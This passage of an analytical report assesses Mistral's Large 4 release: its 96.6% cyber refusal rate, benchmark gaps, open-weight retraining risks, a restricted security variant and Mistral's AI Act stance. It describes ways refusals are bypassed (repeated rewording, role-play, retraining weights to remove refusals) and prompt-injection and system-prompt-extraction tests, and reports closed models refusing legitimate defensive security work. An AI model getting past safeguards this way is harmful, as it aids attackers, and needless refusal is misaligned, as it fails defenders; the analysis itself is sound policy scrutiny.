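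An average can also hide a poor result on one benchmark. If Mistral gave each benchmark equal weight, Large 4 could have refused every request in StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench but carried out one in ten of AgentHarm's tasks. Separate figures for the three benchmarks would have shown whether this happened.

### What counts as a refusal by the model?

The result also depends on the set-up, as it did with Mistral 7B's safety prompt in 2023. Mistral's caption mentions the three benchmarks' prompts but no attack methods. Mistral may have sent only the plain requests, in which case the JailbreakBench result doesn't show that Large 4 withstood attempts to trick it, despite the benchmark's name. This matters because earlier Mistral models' refusals were easy to get around in the informal tests in *Hannibal Mistral*.

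xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is more specific. It states that the AgentHarm results come from the setting without an attack, and it compares results with and without a refusal policy in the system prompt. Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests with the policy in place. Mistral's caption doesn't mention a system prompt, and a deployer who writes a different one may get a different refusal rate.

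It is also unclear whether a filter was active during Mistral's test. Ubicloud, a cloud company that tests open models, excludes prompts that a provider's filter blocked before they reached the model, and reports them separately. Mistral attributes its result to the model's "built-in guardrails", which suggests that Large 4 itself refused the prompts. If so, the figure also applies to the downloaded weights, unless someone modifies them.

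The test covers only cyber requests, but *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 96.6% as the refusal rate for malicious requests in general. The figure does not show how Large 4 responds to requests about nerve agents, suicide or the sexual exploitation of children. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench also have prompts on other subjects, and Mistral could have reported those results with little extra work.

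### Does Large 4 separate defence from attack?

Mistral claims that the guardrails distinguish defensive security work from malicious requests. The model has the skills for both. The preview solved 37 of the 40 security competition exercises in Cybench (93%). According to Gerke in *Large 4*, it also solved 18 of 19 tasks within 40 minutes in Mistral's own contest, two more than the runner-up, GLM-5.2.

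The high refusal rate is consistent with these scores because competition exercises, which involve finding a planted flaw, are legitimate tasks that don't call for refusal. Together, the results show that Large 4 can do skilled security work and usually refuses openly criminal requests.

Some other developers set different limits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on CyberGym-E2E and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, because they declined the tasks. ITPro attributes these scores to Cybench, but the figures in Tom's Hardware show that they belong to CyberGym-E2E. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that the filters of closed models block this work. This criticism is fair, because a security team that wants to reproduce a flaw in its own software gets little help from a model that refuses.

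But reproducing a flaw is also an early step in exploiting it. A model has only the request and any attached files to go on, and an attacker can present someone else's software as their own. To test the claim properly, Mistral would need pairs of requests for the same technical work, one from a plausible defender and one from an attacker who hides the purpose. Most prompts in the three refusal benchmarks make the harm plain, and the security benchmarks include no attackers. Large 4 could therefore do very well on both kinds of benchmark without being able to distinguish defenders from attackers in difficult cases.

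The remaining 3.4% is also less reassuring if a user keeps rewording a request. If each rewording had an independent 3.4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the model may refuse some requests every time, but nobody tracks how many attempts a user makes on a private copy.

### What changes once people have the weights

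Mistral concedes that Large 4 could help with real attacks and says it has strengthened the safeguards for this reason, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026). According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, Mistral also warns that its API protections do not automatically carry over to self-hosted copies, and that teams running the model locally need their own. This warning is clearer than the ones Mistral gave with most of its earlier models, and it came with the release rather than after complaints.

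According to the same report, Mistral adjusts its safeguards using data from live monitoring, which it can do for the API but not for private copies. People with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. No refusal rate is known for a version of Large 4 retrained this way. The Cybench score is the better guide to what such a version could do, because removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove skills.

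Large 4's size offers some protection. The examples on its Hugging Face card use eight graphics processors, and a compressed version needs four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 chips. Retraining a model usually takes more memory than running it. Unlike Mistral 7B, Large 4 is therefore out of reach for most people with a home computer. But well-funded criminals can rent the hardware, and once one group has retrained the model and shared the result, others with enough hardware can use it.

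Mistral also wants customers to be able to change the limits, and it advertises that organisations can run advanced security work "under their own policies". A bank's security team, for example, may have good reasons to allow requests that Large 4 would refuse by default. The published refusal rate therefore applies only to the default setting.

### The restricted variant

On the day Mistral released the weights of Large 4, Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, announced early access to a variant for advanced security work. Mistral did not make this variant, its most specialised version of the model, public. It is meant for penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), vulnerability assessments and simulated attacks.

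According to Le Café du Geek, only vetted partners under contract have access, and they may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Boursorama reports that Orange Cyberdefense adds access management, records of use, safety testing of the model and human supervision, with experts responsible for every critical action. CNA's *Orange unit signs deal to Mistral's latest AI cybersecurity model* reports that Orange will introduce the model gradually, starting with selected services for companies and public bodies.

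Mistral knows from the contract who the user is, and an investigator can later use the log to find out what that user did. Because intent is hard to judge from a prompt, checking the customer is probably a more reliable way to separate defenders from attackers than relying on the model's refusals.

How much the restriction prevents depends on how far the variant surpasses the public model, and Mistral is not known to have published a comparison. Keeping the variant private holds back real capability if the special training adds a great deal, but a skilled group could produce something similar from the public weights if the training mainly reduces refusals. Orange's experts will help improve the variant with feedback from their work, according to ChannelNews' *Orange Cyberdefense s’allie à Mistral AI pour renforcer ses services de cybersécurité*, so the gap may grow.

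### The model card and the documentation checklist

Judging by the summary in news.at, the Hugging Face card describes the model's design in some detail. Each token passes through four of 128 experts plus one that all tokens share, and the model can take in up to a million tokens at once. Whether the card has a safety section is unconfirmed. The table therefore combines the card with Mistral's announcements and statements reported in the press up to 1 November 2026.

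| Checklist item | What Mistral disclosed about Large 4 | What was missing or not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Coding, agents, cyber defence, finance and law; ranks behind some Chinese open models | Uses that Mistral advises against |
| Refusal training | "Built-in guardrails" | How Mistral trained them |
| Refusal results | 96.6% on cyber requests, with figures for the preview and four rivals | Other subjects; results for each benchmark; results under attack |
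| Bias and toxicity results | None known | Any test, in any of the model's 160 or more languages |
| Dangerous capabilities | Strong cyber results, presented as a selling point | Any CBRN test; any test with the refusals trained away |
| Red-teaming and outside testing | Three weeks of testing by firms and state authorities | Most testers' names; their methods; their findings on misuse |
| Safeguards supplied | Moderation on the API; a warning that private copies lack it | A filter included with the weights |
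| Reasons for judging the release acceptable | General arguments for open weights and for defenders | A risk threshold; an argument from test results |

Deployers can add Shieldstral and write their own rule for cyber requests. In its 6 October announcement, Mistral promised details of the later stages of training, which might cover refusals. No technical report on Large 4 is known.

The most serious gap is the lack of a known test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Mistral promotes Large 4 as a "strong research assistant" in science, according to ITPro, and an earlier model, Mistral Small, did worst in Enkrypt's later weapons tests. Specialists in chemistry and biology would be needed to judge whether Large 4's answers about such weapons would work, but its known testers worked in cybersecurity.

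### Mistral's reasons for releasing the weights

Mistral mainly argues that defenders need a capable model that nobody can take away from them. It points out that losing access during an attack can itself be a security risk. This was a practical concern by October because, as *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports, the United States had temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models in June. A vetted partner programme like the one for Orange would solve the problem of refusals, but defenders would still need a downloaded copy to be sure of keeping access.

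Mistral also argues that attackers increasingly get around the safeguards of closed models, so those models' refusals mostly hinder defenders. If so, attackers can presumably get around Large 4's refusals too, and the 96.6% offers less protection than the 29 October announcement implies.

According to CNA, Stock acknowledged that once the model is out, "it’s impossible to contain access," but said he was not comfortable with a world without open weights. That is a reason for releasing open models in general, but it does not establish how dangerous a model would have to be before Mistral kept its weights private.

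A stronger argument would have been that releasing Large 4 added little marginal risk. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%), scored higher than Large 4 (51%) on the Cyber Index. By that measure, someone looking for a downloadable model to misuse in a cyberattack already had options at least as good, and those would have remained available if Mistral had withheld Large 4. Mistral published the scores but is not known to have made this argument, which would have been awkward to make alongside its claim to lead open models in cyber defence. The argument would also cover only cyber risks, because Mistral has published no comparable results for chemistry or biology.

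## Why did the safety information change?

Mistral has given reasons for some of the safety steps it took with Large 4, but no known company statement explains why it moved from posting bare torrent links to reporting refusal rates and outside testing. Anyone looking for the causes has to compare its leaders' statements about safety with the order of events.

### The founders' promises

In a seven-page memo for their first investors in 2023, Mistral's founders called safety one of the company's "North stars". They promised to release models "in a well-staged way", to have a red team test them and to fix the problems it found, and to ensure that people could use the models only for purposes in line with Mistral's values. Smith and Lewin (2023) reported on the memo for the news site Sifted that June in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, and a later copy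 is online as Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo* (2024).

This passage comes near the end of the memo, in the plan for raising another 200 million. The founders expected the approach to win over large institutions and bring in states as investors. They were already using safety as a selling point before Mistral had a product. Earlier in the memo, they argued that secret models are kept out of safety-critical products because nobody can inspect them to guarantee safe outputs, and that customers in fields such as health would be able to audit Mistral's models.

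The first release, Mistral 7B, didn't follow this plan. Mistral AI's companion post, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), described the model as "usable without restrictions anywhere", which rules out limiting it to approved purposes. The post doesn't mention a red team. Mistral now wanted application developers to choose their own guardrails instead of depending on "the choices and biases of black-box model providers".

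### What did Mistral want from the AI Act?

Seven weeks later, Arthur Mensch used this division of labour in an argument about the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating. The member states disagreed about what to require from the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. According to JD Supra's *Monthly notes on digital technology and law*, Spain, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, had proposed safety obligations that varied with the type of model. In mid-November, France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to scrap the onerous obligations.

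Mensch took the same side in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November, writing, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He again compared language models to programming languages, pointing out that the law bans malware but not C. He considered the models a more abstract way of programming computers and saw nothing in their behaviour that justified new rules.

He also thought model makers would become careful without being regulated directly. In a podcast interview summarised by TubeGraph, he proposed that regulators put pressure on the companies that make applications, which would then make demands of their suppliers and create a "second order pressure" on model makers. This can only work if application makers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one before they choose. In November 2023, the main figure Mistral offered them was a perfect refusal score, achieved with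 its safety prompt on requests it had not published.

That December, VentureBeat mentioned reports that Mistral was lobbying the European Parliament for lighter rules on open-source AI. Mistral denied lobbying to block regulation, according to TechCrunch's *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules*. It supported the aim of safe applications but thought lawmakers had turned a product-safety law into a bureaucracy that would hold back European start-ups. Mistral also had an ally in Cédric O, a former French digital minister whom the memo lists as part of the founding team. TecnoAndroid's *Scetticismo e dubbi sull'IAG per il CEO di Mistral* (2024) describes him as a shareholder who argued for looser EU rules to help the company grow. None of this proves that Mistral shaped the French position, which Germany and Italy shared.

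Critics raised several objections to the argument. Product-safety law starts from what a product is for, but *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argued that a foundation model has countless possible purposes, many of which its developer never foresaw. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* accepted that deployers must manage the risks of their own products, but pointed out that deployers can't undo biases in the training data. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* warned that developers might escape responsibility by ruling out high-risk uses in a boilerplate disclaimer.

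The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* argued that regulating only applications would mostly burden smaller businesses, while a few large developers regulated themselves. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called it a "gross mistake" to leave foundation models without mandatory rules.

The critics were right at least about information, because only the developer knows what went into a model and which tests it failed. How heavy the duties should be is a separate question, and Mistral's worry about small companies was reasonable. The final Act gave Mistral part of what it wanted through its exemption for open-source models.

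### What stayed the same, and what changed

Mistral still leaves most safety decisions to deployers, including which rules apply to security work with Large 4. The model's licence excludes any warranty for the model or its outputs. Arab48 points out that this leaves users to judge whether the model suits their purpose.

Mensch has also continued to dismiss warnings about catastrophe. Ta Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he called them mostly a diversion and extreme risks "science fiction", and said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. In October he told the radio station France Inter that the main risk was two or three companies controlling the technology. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA y prevé cambios* (2026) reports that he blamed recent incidents with AI agents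 on poor design and supervision, and said that AI is still software that its operators can disconnect. But anyone who downloads a model becomes its operator, and someone using it for an attack has no reason to disconnect it.

Mistral's expectations of the technology have changed more. In 2024 Mensch compared pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to wanting to create a God. By May 2026, according to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*, his co-founder Guillaume Lample expected general AI or superintelligence "very soon" and argued that Europe needed its own.

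Mistral also now admits that one of its models could be dangerous. In the post that accompanied the Large 4 weights, reproduced in Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026), Mistral reports that it monitored cybersecurity use of the preview and saw "a potential for uplift to conduct real attacks". Mensch had argued in 2023 that the behaviour of these models justified no new rules and that society should police their use, but by 2026 Mistral was policing some of that use itself, at least on its own servers.

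### Five possible causes

The table shows what we would expect to see if each cause were real and how good the evidence for it is. "Documented" means someone involved has named the cause, "inferred" means the timing or content fits it, and "conjecture" means it is merely possible.

| Possible cause | When information should appear | What it should cover | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Soon after a complaint | The fault that critics found | Documented by the critics for the 2023 notice; conjecture for the refusal rates |
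| Business customers' demands | With products for companies | Filters, security of agents, documents for buyers | Documented for filters and customer documents; inferred for the refusal rates |
| EU law | Around August 2025 and August 2026 | What the Act lists, which doesn't include refusal rates | Inferred for the governance pages; conjecture for the outside testing |
| Rising cyber capability | When a model becomes useful to attackers | Cyber risks | Documented for the changed guardrails; inferred for the testing and refusal rates |
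| Competition with closed developers | When rivals' safety is in the news | Comparisons that favour Mistral | Inferred for the way Mistral presents its results; conjecture for the decision to publish them |

### Criticism explains the notice but not the staged release

Mistral's 2023 notice about missing moderation came within days of Paul Röttger's complaint and covered the fault he pointed out. Only the critics have linked the two, but no other explanation for the notice fits the timing nearly as well.

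Enkrypt AI's much more serious findings about the Pixtral models in May 2025 had less visible effect. Neither Mistral's Magistral paper the following month nor the card for Large 3 that December included refusal rates. One difference is that Mistral could partly address Röttger's complaint with three sentences, whereas addressing Enkrypt's findings would have taken new tests and perhaps new training.

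Mistral published refusal rates for Large 4 about three months after the Future of Life Institute ranked the company last for safety. The ranking may have prompted this, but Mistral has not said so.

Criticism probably doesn't explain why Mistral staged the release of Large 4. Mistral announced the outside testing in the same post as the model, before anyone could complain about the weights, and it must have arranged access for state authorities in advance. The founders had already promised staged releases and a red team in 2023, but Mistral didn't keep that promise for Mixtral, so the promise alone doesn't explain why it did for Large 4.

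Mistral may have released Large 4's weights after the preview partly for reasons unrelated to safety. It was still training the model when it opened the preview, so the final weights didn't exist yet. The delay also gave Mistral three weeks as the only company that could sell access. Neither reason explains why it gave security specialists a version with reduced moderation in the meantime.

### Customers and the law

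Business customers are a plausible cause of the change because Mistral has aimed at them from the start. TNW's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) reported that the company would target business clients in research, customer care and marketing. Its hosted service was still in preparation then, so few customers could have been asking for filters. Mistral launched its moderation API in November 2024, once it had a commercial platform. It offered "technical documentation for customers" in its December 2025 announcement of Large 3, and in 2026 it justified Shieldstral by saying that deployers have different needs.

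A less noticed result in the October 2026 post fits this explanation especially well. Mistral tested Large 4 on the B3 Agent Security Benchmark, which covers attempts to extract an agent's system prompt or inject malicious code. The model resisted 97.1% of attacks, up from 93.3% for the preview, so the share that succeeded fell by more than half. Resisting these attacks protects the company running the agent, whereas refusing harmful requests mainly protects other people from the agent's users.

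Mistral concluded that "anyone hosting the model can run a safe agent without additional tuning". That goes too far, because about one attack in 34 still succeeded and the test provides little evidence about how the model handles harmful requests from the agent's own user. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* also attributes to Mistral a warning that teams hosting the model need their own protections, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Releasebot's copy of the post doesn't include the warning, so the warning may come from the model card or from the reporter.

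Customers' needs did not consistently drive disclosure. Mistral recommended Mistral Small 3 for legal and medical work but released it without safety results. Large customers can ask for information privately, which may be why their demands don't always lead to public documentation. Customers can also want fewer refusals, and Mistral advertises that Large 4 performs defensive work "without unnecessary refusals".

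EU law is the best explanation for the governance pages. The pages use the AI Act's terms, and Mensch probably would not have published them voluntarily, since he had argued against regulating models at all. Mistral told AFP that it complies with the Act, but did not say that the Act is why it publishes more.

The dates alone don't show whether the Act caused these changes. Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026, two days after the Commission gained the power to issue fines, but the Act doesn't require an open-weight developer to supply a filter. The 2023 notice came before the Act was law, so the Act doesn't explain it either. The Act's role in the outside testing of Large 4 is less clear, because it requires adversarial tests only for systemic-risk models and, according to news.at, Mistral's documents don't classify this one.

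### Cyber capability and competition

Of the five causes, Mistral itself cites only rising cyber capability as a reason for changing Large 4's safeguards. After describing the potential for real attacks, it wrote, "We are modifying our guardrails accordingly." The safety information also fits this cause. The refusal rate covers only malicious cyber requests, the known tester works in security, and Mistral restricts only the variant for advanced security work.

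Two facts suggest that capability doesn't fully explain the change. In May 2026, Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. Mistral had released Medium 3.5 a few weeks earlier with no cyber test on its model card and no known period of outside testing. If Mensch was right, Mistral's models had this capability before their documentation addressed it. He may have exaggerated, since he was arguing that the French army didn't need the American model.

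Mistral published the weights in the same post where it acknowledged the danger. A developer motivated mainly by the risk would have finished changing the guardrails before releasing the weights.

The timing of events in late 2026 is consistent with competition with closed developers as an explanation. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of internal safety tests. *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* reports that Mensch said on television the next day that the American safety debate had covered for some competitors' "negligence". TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* notes that he did not deny the problem, and wanted companies to monitor and contain their agents instead of slowing down. Mistral announced Large 4 a week later.

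Mistral pitched Large 4 as doing defensive work that closed models refuse. An obvious objection is that it would then help attackers too, which Mistral can answer with the model's 96.6% refusal rate. But Mistral compared this rate only with other open models' rates. If it had published the figure mainly to beat OpenAI and Anthropic, it would probably have included their models, unless they refused even more. Mistral doesn't give competition as a reason for publishing the figure.

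Z.ai, an open-weight competitor, may have had more influence on the staged release. It had already released GLM-5.3 in similar stages, starting with vetted security partners. Mistral knew the model because it began offering GLM-5.3 to its own customers in August, according to Cybernews. Mistral may have copied the procedure, but this is conjecture.

### Is the new information mainly advertising?

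A sceptic could read most of the Large 4 material as marketing. Mistral put the refusal rate next to praise from security companies, and The Straits Times' *France's Mistral unveils 'Le Chonk', its latest model in sovereign AI push* describes a launch aimed at clients who want security and control over their data. Mensch's call for better monitoring and containment also promotes something that Mistral sells to businesses. Even the admission about real attacks may attract buyers, since they may infer that a model able to help attackers could also help defenders.

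Mistral's choice of results supports this reading. It published figures on cyber refusals and agent security, which its customers care about, but none on suicide, bias or biological weapons. It also left two open models with higher cyber scores out of the refusal comparison, which made it easier to claim first place.

Figures published for commercial reasons can still be accurate, and commercial motives can lead to useful disclosure. Mensch's theory in 2023 was that customers would push model makers towards safety, and the agent security result is consistent with that. The theory works less well for people who aren't customers, such as a hospital attacked with a private copy of Large 4, which would have no contract that let it demand anything from Mistral. Rafe Pilling, a threat analyst at the security company Sophos, wants monitoring and controls for advanced models wherever they come from,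 according to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*.

### Can outsiders check more than any report would tell them?

Mistral's oldest defence is that open weights make a developer's own safety report less important. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* lends this some support by suggesting that regulators might consider how far a developer lets third parties verify its model, including through open source.

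Outsiders discovered how Mistral 7B responded to harmful requests before Mistral had told anyone. They can also ask questions that a developer wouldn't think of. *Hannibal Mistral* asked models which characters they identified with, and a small Mistral model from December 2025 named the fictional murderer Hannibal Lecter about half the time. It also found that recent Mistral models answered harmful requests when they were put in even a simple role-play. A company choosing a chatbot for the public would learn more from the role-play result than from most of Mistral's model cards.

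Outsiders can test the public weights only after the release, when it is too late for a bad result to prevent it. Few have the hardware to run Large 4, and testing the weights can't show what result would have made Mistral withhold the model.

Published details also make outside checks more useful. If Mistral listed the exact cyber prompts behind its 96.6% figure and the settings it used, others could repeat the test on the downloaded weights and then try the same prompts inside a role-play.
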